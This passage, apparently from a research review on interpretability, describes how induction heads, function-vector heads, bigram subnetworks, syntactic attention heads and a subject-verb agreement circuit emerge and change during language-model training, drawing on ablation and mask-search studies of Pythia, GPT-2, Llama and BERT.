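Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, computed both scores in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They defined each model's induction heads and FV heads as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Zero overlap means little in the smallest models, since 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head. In most models, though, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the FV score.

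They then ablated 1% to 20% of all heads (roughly 10 to 205 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B) by replacing their outputs with average outputs. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models, and ablating induction heads reduced it more than ablating random heads.

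Because some heads score high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, removing induction heads except those in the top 2% by FV score, and FV heads except those in the top 2% by induction score. With these exclusions, in models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered it substantially. They plot the drops against the share of heads removed and don't give a single figure per model. In Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

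The control doesn't separate the two kinds of head completely. FV heads tend to rank just below the top 2% for induction, so many of the "non-induction" FV heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed may still have had considerable induction scores.

Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the earlier evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning therefore concerns a different ability from few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in three models with up to 3 billion parameters.

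### The change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also computed both scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. In all seven models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores rose gradually until the end of training. With so few checkpoints, these step counts are approximate.

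Many heads that ended as strong function vector (FV) heads had induction scores early in training as high as those of the specialized induction heads. Their induction scores then declined while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw this shift in all the Pythia models but don't count the heads, calling them "many" in one place and "some" in another. Other FV heads had low induction scores throughout.

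They never saw an FV head turn into an induction head. Timing alone could explain much of this. Induction heads form thousands of steps before FV scores begin to rise, so hardly any head had the chance to be an FV head first. The one-way pattern is therefore weak evidence that FV heads grow out of induction heads.

Early induction heads can also lose their induction pattern without becoming FV heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Of all the heads in the first or final group of induction heads, only about a third were in both.

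In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads became attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text. Ablating them when they had just formed lowered accuracy at copying random tokens by 10.2 percentage points. Ablating them at the end of training raised it by 0.3 points, which was no worse than ablating random heads in the same layers. In OLMoE, two strong early induction heads began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. One of them lost its induction score entirely, but ablating it still lowered copying accuracy by 3.1 points, because finding the previous occurrence is a step in copying.

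The three Pythia heads are good candidates for vestigial components because they remain in the model but no longer contribute to copying. But Xu tested them only on random tokens and did not measure FV scores. A head that attends to the first token of random text might attend to the example answers in a few-shot prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's 1-billion-parameter Pythia differs from Xu's mainly in being trained on deduplicated data, so heads that appear not to contribute in Xu's study might be FV heads in theirs.

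### Stepping stone, shared parts or artifact

Yin and Steinhardt favor the view that induction heads are an early version of function vector (FV) heads, which the model abandons as the more effective FV mechanism develops. This is plausible because separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier match, and an FV head attends to the answers that followed the example questions. A head that already attends to roughly the right places would mainly have to change what it copies, from the identity of a token to information about the task.

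Their alternative explanation is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. The induction score would then fall because the head divides its attention among several uses, not because another mechanism has replaced induction. They argue against this explanation by noting that removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy, but this argument depends on the imperfect control.

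Other studies disagree about how much the two mechanisms share. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between FV heads and "symbolic" induction heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA whatthe tokens are. In its own test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86% without any examples. With seven symbolic induction heads switched off, the vector still raised it to 65%, so it only partly replaced their contribution. For the pattern ABB, switching them off made no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that are organized like an induction circuit and carry the task of adding one to a sum. None of them was an FV head, so a similar structure doesn't imply that the same heads do both.

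A third possibility is that the scores exaggerate the change. A high induction score doesn't prove that a head copies anything, because the score measures only attention. The FV score depends on whether later layers can use the head's output, so a head could carry information about the task at step 5,000 and still score near zero because the rest of the model can't yet do the task. Some of the apparent conversion would then be a change in the surrounding network. But few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the time induction heads appear, well before FV scores rise. That early improvement may come partly from copying answers that recur in the examples.

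### Training with less copying

Suppressing induction during training would help to separate these explanations, because they predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result if induction is suppressed |
|---|---|
| Stepping stone | FV heads fail to form, or form late |
| Shared parts | FV heads form, but still attend to matching positions |
| Artifact of the scores | FV heads form on schedule, in heads that need never have copied |

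Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came closest to running this experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia settings but left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and, with them, most of the incentive to copy. At step 5,000, the model copied random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying didn't come from having fewer tokens in the loss.

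Only one of the 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Six of the ten heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, which confirms that a head can have a high induction score without copying.

FV heads still formed and mattered for few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. The modified model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues also kept the correct answer out of the examples, the modified model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The ability to do these tasks emerged at a similar time in both models, and a 2.8-billion-parameter pair showed similar trends.

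This counts against the strong version of the stepping-stone account, in which FV heads need the early surge of induction heads. A weaker version remains possible, because some matching attention survived and an FV head may need only that. Part of this attention may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into the later layers of an untrained model. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of normal training. Heads disposed to match from the start could become induction heads first and FV heads later without one function depending on the other.

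The runs were also short, stopping at step 19,900, about 14% of the way through a full Pythia run. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, FV scores had only recently begun to rise by then, so a delay in the later growth of FV heads would not have shown up.

A more decisive experiment would intervene on particular heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects FV heads. Starting from an early Pythia checkpoint, researchers could block matching attention in the induction heads that normally become FV heads, lift the block around step 16,000, and see whether those heads, other heads, or none become FV heads. Tracing the modified model's FV heads back through training would also show whether they went through a phase of matching attention.

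Speeding up induction would also test this link. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an architectural change by Olsson and colleagues that let one-layer models learn in context and made the transition come earlier in deeper ones. If the same change also made FV heads form earlier, that would support the stepping-stone account. Şahin and colleagues cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads by reweighting the training tokens. Wang and Murfet's model had 3 million parameters, probably too few for FV heads, since even Pythia 70M had low FV scores.

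### The induction heads that remain

Larger models still use their remaining induction heads for verbatim copying, though they lose so little few-shot accuracy without them that the heads could look like leftovers. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated the heads that contributed most to copying random tokens in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 could then no longer copy nonsense, but it still translated words and gave synonyms and antonyms. With 32 of these heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

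Llama 2 could still copy lists of English words because it has a second way to copy them. Feucht and colleagues describe "concept" induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning as a unit. Ablating these heads damaged translation but not the copying of English words. Either set of heads is enough for ordinary copying, so a test that removes only one set can make that set look unnecessary.

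Concept heads may develop in a similar way to FV heads. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, some of the strongest concept heads had scored high on copying single tokens earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The ablation results also differed in Pythia, where removing the token-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head are partly fused in Pythia, which trained on far less text. Yin and Steinhardt found only a small effect in the same model, perhaps because they spared the top FV heads and Feucht and colleagues did not.

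Induction heads also help more as the text gets longer. When Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of the heads in their models, the harm from losing induction heads grew with position in a 4,096-token text, while the harm from losing FV heads levelled off. Much of this effect would not show up in few-shot prompts with short examples.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. Kapl and colleagues trained one model by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers until it had 36. Ten of the final model's twelve strongest induction heads traced back to two heads that already had high induction scores before the first duplication. Removing large numbers of induction heads lowered this model's few-shot performance more than that of a model with 36 layers from the start, although FV heads mattered more than induction heads in both models.

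These results show that large models use their induction heads as a group, but not that they use every one. Removing a few dozen heads at once doesn't show which of them contribute. Xu's three Pythia heads also suggest that listing a finished model's induction heads is a poor way to find leftover ones, because heads that are no longer used may have stopped attending like induction heads. Early checkpoints are better for identifying them.

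## The bigram subnetwork that stays in language models

Before a language model has induction heads, it learns which tokens tend to follow which. A bigram prediction is based on the current token alone. After "New", for example, it gives "York" the same probability whatever the text is about. A unigram prediction uses only how common each token is, while trigrams and longer n-grams use the last two or more tokens.

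Finished language models predict far better than bigram models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that finished models still contain small sets of weights that make nearly pure bigram predictions on their own. The models fail when these weights are removed.

### From single tokens to longer phrases

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models for 1 million steps. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences.

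The researchers also compared the language models' surprisals with those of n-gram models on a million tokens of unseen text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. The language models' surprisals were most like those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then most like those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order. Some of this similarity could arise because common tokens are easy for any good model to predict. But *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that four models with different architectures first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it, which a steady improvement in accuracy wouldn't explain.

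*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Around step 900, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the bigram frequencies of its training text. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it began to rely on its position embeddings, which it needed to learn common three- and four-token sequences. The induction circuit formed later. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that every transformer goes through these stages.

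Why the simple statistics come first is less certain. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, write the average loss as a sum over statistics of the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial^{\alpha} L(\mu)}{\alpha!}\;\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input written as a list of numbers, $\mu$ is its mean, and $\alpha$ specifies which entries of $x$ to multiply together. Low-order terms involve only one or two entries. For text, these correspond to the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Belrose and colleagues argue that high-order terms contribute little at the start of training, so gradient descent works on the low-order ones first. Biderman and colleagues suggest in their position paper that networks may simply learn whatever occurs most often, and that simple patterns happen to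 be the frequent ones.

Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia models on text generated by unigram and bigram models. The loss on this text fell early in training, rose as the Pythia models learned more complex patterns, and then fell even lower. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning. A prompt is much too short to show how often each pair of tokens occurs in a language, so a fully trained model that predicts bigram text well probably still has those frequencies in its weights.

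### Finding the subnetwork

To locate this information, Chang and Bergen froze a trained model and searched for a mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero.

1. They gave each weight its own adjustable number and passed it through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result multiplies the weight.
2. They trained only these numbers, to minimize

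$$L(M) = \text{CrossEntropy}\left(P_{bigram},\, \text{model}_M\right) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the bigram probabilities. The second is the average value of the mask, so a larger $\lambda$ favors keeping fewer weights.

3. They made the sigmoid steeper at every step, until almost all the mask values were close to 0 or 1.

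The mask applied to all the weights except the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the normalization layers. The resulting subnetworks were small, and their surprisals correlated much more strongly with those of a bigram model than the full models' surprisals did.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of maskable weights | Bigram correlation, subnetwork | Bigram correlation, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
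| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

Allowing the subnetwork more weights improved its match to bigram predictions up to about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. On its own, the Pythia 1B subnetwork produces text such as "the most of the most popular in the first time", similar to the output of Chang, Tu and Bergen's models at training step 1,000.

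The first layer's MLP block holds more of the subnetwork than any other block. This makes sense because an MLP block processes each position separately, and a bigram prediction needs only the current token. In the finished Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLP blocks. Its weights in attention layers are more often in the value and output matrices than in the query and key matrices, which determine which positions a head attends to.

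Chang and Bergen also measured how the first layer rotates the residual stream. They fitted a linear map from each layer's activity to the activity at the output, and calculated the median angle by which the map rotates that activity. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced this angle from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, while the angle back to the input embeddings grew from 0 to 56.2 degrees. The first layer therefore turns the stream from representing the current token towards predicting the next one. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this rotation, far more than random subnetworks of the same size and layout did.

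### What happens when it is removed

When Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's weights to zero in the fully trained models, the loss rose sharply. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large stopped producing sentences, and GPT-2 large printed only line breaks. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same blocks had almost no effect on the loss.

They also removed "optimal" subnetworks, which they found by the same search but with the full model's own predictions as the target. Removing the bigram subnetworks did about as much harm, and sometimes more, although the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger.

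The damage is much greater than the loss of bigram statistics alone would cause, since a model without them could still copy from earlier text or follow a grammatical pattern. The collapse suggests that later layers depend on the first layer's output, much as an induction head depends on the previous-token head below it. That output may produce bigram predictions when the rest of the model adds nothing to it.

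### Through pretraining

To see when the subnetwork forms, Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The full model resembled a bigram model most closely early in training and then diverged from it. The subnetwork's bigram correlation kept rising for more than two thousand steps after that, peaking around step 4,000. The subnetwork was still present at the end of training, at step 143,000. The results were similar for Pythia 160M and a retrained GPT-2 small.

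After the peak, the subnetwork became less compact. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000, so the finished model needs more weights to reach the same correlation. The subnetwork also spread from the first MLP block into other layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the subnetwork's weights for more refined predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to isolate.

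The rest of the model could also have caused both changes. The search always keeps the current token embeddings, which continue to change during training. Combining the layers from step 4,000 with the final embeddings, and vice versa, would show whether the layers or the embeddings make the subnetwork less compact.

### Does the model use it, or did the search build it?

A mask search is itself a form of training, and with hundreds of millions of weights to choose from, it might assemble a bigram predictor that the model never uses as one. Chang and Bergen therefore tested how well the search could produce a bigram predictor from networks with random weights, this time without any pressure to keep the mask small.

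| Where they searched | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings and output matrix | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embeddings and output matrix only, no subnetwork | 0.305 | 0.628 |

A subnetwork of random weights with trained embeddings matched bigram predictions as well as one from the trained model. A high correlation with bigram predictions is therefore poor evidence that training built a bigram mechanism in the layers. Chang and Bergen accept that the subnetwork search may be too strong a probe, and they don't claim that finished models make hidden bigram predictions. They add that other weights might also match bigram predictions, so the subnetwork may not be unique.

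The argument that the subnetwork matters rests on the removal experiments and on its overlap with the optimal subnetwork, which was found by a search that did not target bigrams. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights also belong to the optimal subnetwork, about 15 times the share expected by chance. In the other models, the overlap was 4 to 13 times the chance level.

The random control matches the number of weights and their layers but not their magnitudes, and a mask search probably favors large weights. Removing the largest weights from the same blocks would be a stricter comparison. The test on random networks doesn't show whether random layers contain a bigram predictor as small as 0.17% of the model, because it searches without pressure for a small mask, and such a search usually keeps about half of the weights.

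Even so, the subnetwork isn't vestigial, because the finished model depends on these weights, whatever their function. The evidence on the other three tests is thinner. Early use is inferred from the full model's bigram-like behavior, since the removal experiments were done on finished models. For descent, the searches show that the subnetwork stays mainly in the same block, but not that it consists of the same weights. Applying the mask from step 4,000 to the final model would be a simple check, since each weight has a fixed place. Nobody has tested dependence by preventing the early bigram phase, which would be hard with ordinary text because token pairs are informative throughout training.

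### Early solutions that are displaced

In small transformers, by contrast, some early solutions disappear. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, every training sequence comes from a new random Markov chain with two or three symbols, so the network must estimate the chain's statistics from the prompt. After the sequence A B A B A B A, a unigram strategy slightly favors A, which fills four of the seven positions. A bigram strategy counts what followed each A, adds one to each of the two symbols' counts, and gives B a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2)$, or 0.8.

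The networks stay near the unigram strategy for a long time before they switch to the bigram one. The researchers explain the switch with a simplified model, in which a vector sets how far back the first layer looks and a matrix sets which symbols the second layer matches. Looking at the current position and matching every symbol equally gives unigram counts. Looking one position back and matching only identical symbols gives bigram counts. The switch overwrites the weights that gave unigram counts, so no separate unigram part remains. This account is established only for the simplified model, which, unlike the full networks, spends little or no time in the unigram phase when trained.

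Transformers don't need the unigram phase to learn the bigram strategy either. Those trained on chains in which symbol frequencies carried no information learned it much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Heads that store fixed phrases persist less consistently. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the 16 heads of the kind of two-layer transformer Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They ablated each head, collected the tokens whose prediction suffered most, and sorted these by pattern. At step 8,500, the two heads that ended as previous-token heads were still predicting common n-grams. Another first-layer head was completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but by step 50,000 these were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating it,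 and it was matching brackets instead.

Some predictions moved from one head to another during training. At step 8,500, a first-layer head predicted "ago" after phrases like "one year". By the end of training, a second-layer head made this prediction, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only to complete words that end in those letters, such as "Santiago".

Wang and colleagues measured what the heads were losing by computing the local learning coefficient (LLC), the complexity estimate used in the regression studies, for one head at a time. They evaluated it on the outputs of a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases. From about step 6,500, first-layer phrase heads held relatively less information about these phrases, while second-layer phrase heads at first held more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LLC estimates during training are uncertain in absolute terms,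 but they also tested the change directly.

Wang and colleagues took a second-layer head that closes brackets and replaced the first-layer phrase heads' contribution to its input with an average. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, but had little effect on simple ones. The first-layer heads had therefore begun to support the second layer, in a combination they call a multigram circuit. The heads remain and have been reused, but at least some of the phrases they once stored are gone or stored elsewhere.

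Which outcome occurs probably depends on whether the early solution is still useful once the network has a better one. In the Markov task, symbol frequencies add nothing once the network can count pairs. In ordinary text, the current token still helps predict the next one, and later layers can add to a bigram prediction instead of replacing it. Consistent with this, when Chang and Bergen searched for the subnetworks that best imitated Pythia 1B, the ones with very few weights behaved more like a bigram model than like Pythia 1B itself.

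## Syntactic attention in BERT and a grammar circuit in Pythia

Grammar often links words that are not adjacent. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", while a bigram prediction from "cabinet" would favor "is". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied when attention heads begin to connect grammatically related words in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed a single rule, subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models.

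### A sudden turn to syntactic neighbors

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which nearly every word depends on another word, its parent. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Some attention heads in trained BERT models attend mostly between words joined by one type of dependency, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure (SAS) and measure it by inferring a sentence's tree from the attention weights.

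1. For each head $h$ and word $x_i$, they take the word that shares the highest attention weight with $x_i$, in either direction, as the head's guess at the parent:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\,\max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\, \alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

2. For each type of link, they keep the one head that guesses best.
3. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all links that these chosen heads guess correctly.

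They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In three BERT models with different random starting weights, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

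This order fits the idea that the syntactic heads make grammatical ability possible, but it doesn't establish it. Across 25 public BERT models trained from different random seeds, a higher UAS wasn't associated with a lower loss or better BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training.

### Suppressing and rewarding the structure

They added a term to the loss that depends on how much attention passes between words and their parents:

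$$L = L_{MLM} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h}\alpha^h_{ij} + \max_{h}\alpha^h_{ji}$$

$L_{MLM}$ is the usual loss for filling in hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on $x_i$. For each link, the $\lambda$ term counts only the largest attention weight from any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

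| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| SAS rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention prevented the usual jumps in UAS and BLiMP accuracy. BLiMP accuracy stayed above chance, however, and Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training left grammatical ability about as good as before but made the model worse at nearly everything else. At step 100,000, its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 0.59 instead of 0.74.

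Brief suppression at the start of training made the syntactic jump earlier and larger, and at step 100,000 the test loss was 0.02 lower than with ordinary training. The GLUE and BLiMP scores were not significantly better at that step. By step 300,000 the difference in loss was gone, so the evidence supports faster training more than a better final model. The researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that setting gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so part of the gain may be luck.

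Longer suppression did lasting harm. The loss of the suppressed models also dropped suddenly, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. These models attended less to nearby words, and their predictions improved first with long stretches of text and only later with short ones. When the researchers lifted the penalty before this drop, the syntactic jump still occurred. When they lifted the penalty after the drop, the jump never occurred, and lifting it in the middle of the drop produced the worst models on every measure.

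The paper calls this a critical period, but also says it doesn't qualify as one because the model learns the structure as soon as it is allowed to. The two descriptions fit different runs. Models recovered from brief suppression, much as the image classifiers did after four epochs without class selectivity, but they did not recover when suppression continued after the alternative strategy had emerged.

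### Scaffold or competitor

The experiments indicate that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies. When it was suppressed, the model adopted an alternative strategy sooner, and when it was rewarded throughout training, the model lost much of its general ability. The experiments also indicate that syntactic attention is a prerequisite for most of the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures.

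These results do not show that syntactic attention is a scaffold, a structure the finished network could do without. The UAS stayed high after its jump, and Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention only from the start of training. A researcher could test whether it is one by switching on the penalty after BLiMP accuracy has risen. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have needed syntactic attention only to acquire its grammar.

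It is also unclear what the penalty suppresses. Grammatically linked words often stand side by side, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues concede that the cause could be a pattern closely related to syntactic attention. An equally strong penalty on attention between neighboring words with no grammatical link would help separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to nearby words. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues takes the experiment as confirmation that the internal structure brings on grammatical ability. The evidence on timing supports this, since the rise in grammar followed the syntactic jump even when the researchers moved the jump, but the evidence that syntax specifically is responsible is weaker.

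Chen and colleagues intervened during training partly because ablating a finished network can mislead. They describe how an early behavior could become vestigial while other parts of the network come to generate and cancel its signals. Removing the behavior would then damage the network even though the network no longer benefits from it.

An early structure can also affect what the network learns later. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found the jump in UAS in Pythia and small GPT-2 models too. On three of four reading-time datasets, the models' predictions matched human readers best around the time syntactic and induction heads emerged, and the match later got worse. Ablating these heads one at a time gave mixed results across models and texts, but suppressing the specialized heads during training, with a regularizer like the one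 for BERT, reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the emergence of the heads changes later training, which is why removing single heads doesn't undo the effect.

The UAS can't show whether the same heads keep following the same links, because the best head for each type of link is chosen anew at every checkpoint. The score could stay level while one head replaced another.

### Measuring agreement in Pythia

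Yao and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The model is correct on a pair only if it prefers "is" after the first and "are" after the second. They studied Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. Nine of the ten come from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models, varying the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

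At step 512 the models always preferred the singular verb, so none reached 2% accuracy. The median accuracy of the 410M models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps.

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers defined the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. Let $G^b$ be the gap on the original sentences and $G^s$ the gap on their counterparts with the other subject number. For a set of neurons $C$, they computed

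$$Nec(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow avg}}{G^b}, \qquad Suff(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the neurons' activity is set to its average. Sufficiency is how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when the neurons' activity is replaced with their activity on the counterpart sentence.

They then ranked all the MLP neurons at the position of the subject by an estimate of how much each one supports the right verb, roughly its activity multiplied by the gradient of the gap. With $C_k$ as the top $k$ neurons, the measure of spread is

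$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(Nec(C_k),\, Suff(C_k)) \ge 50\%\}$$

A small $k_{50}$ means a few neurons are enough to control at least half of the effect by both standards. The values are estimates because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

### From hundreds of neurons to a few dozen

The table gives $k_{50}$ at six checkpoints. The median covers the eight seeds of Pythia 410M that trained without a serious setback.

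| Step | Median of eight 410M seeds | 410M seed 3 | 410M seed 4 | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 473 | 491 | 446 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 154 | 68 | 357 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 35 | 349 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 20 | 14 | 160 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 14 | 30 | 255 | 31 |

Most of the narrowing took place in the first 18,000 steps, after the models had already learned the task, and it is not visible in their accuracy.

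Early in this change, the set gained new neurons even as it shrank. In the eight ordinary 410M seeds, between 27% and 57% of the neurons in the step-5,000 set were not in the much larger set at step 2,000. From then on, the smaller set at each checkpoint came mostly from the larger one before it. In Pythia 1B, all 21 neurons in the step-18,000 set belonged to the 42-neuron set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

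Yao and colleagues also assembled a circuit by hand for the finished Pythia 1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons, at the subject position, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons, at that position, raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms. Averaging out this circuit reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Its sufficiency was 83%. The circuit worked about as well on Wikipedia sentences, but its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb stood just before the verb. The researchers made several judgment calls in building the circuit and don't claim it is complete.

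### Two runs with a setback

Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the 50 runs they compared, seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia 410M. These were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training. In both, $k_{50}$ rebounded when the loss spiked, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4.

Seed 3 kept solving the agreement task, and its mechanism narrowed again to 30 neurons. Seed 4 lost much of its ability, relearned it, and finished with 255 neurons. Yao and colleagues infer that there is a general pressure towards narrow circuits and that training ended before seed 4's circuit could narrow. The learning rate may also have contributed. The Pythia schedule lowers it towards the end of training, so the last 20,000 steps would change the weights less than 20,000 earlier steps.

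By the end, seeds 3 and 4 had built largely new mechanisms rather than just spreading the old ones over more neurons. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 was among its final 30, and only one of seed 4's 35 was among its final 255. Seeds 2 and 9, which had no loss spikes, also gained neurons after step 50,000 (from 23 to 48 and from 36 to 58), but they kept nearly all the old ones. A rising $k_{50}$ can therefore mean either that a mechanism has spread to more neurons or that another has replaced it.

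### A change of heads

The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more than the neurons did. The table shows the three main heads of Pythia 1B, each scored by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Head | Step 2,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 51% | 25% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | under 4% | 12% | 41% | 67% |

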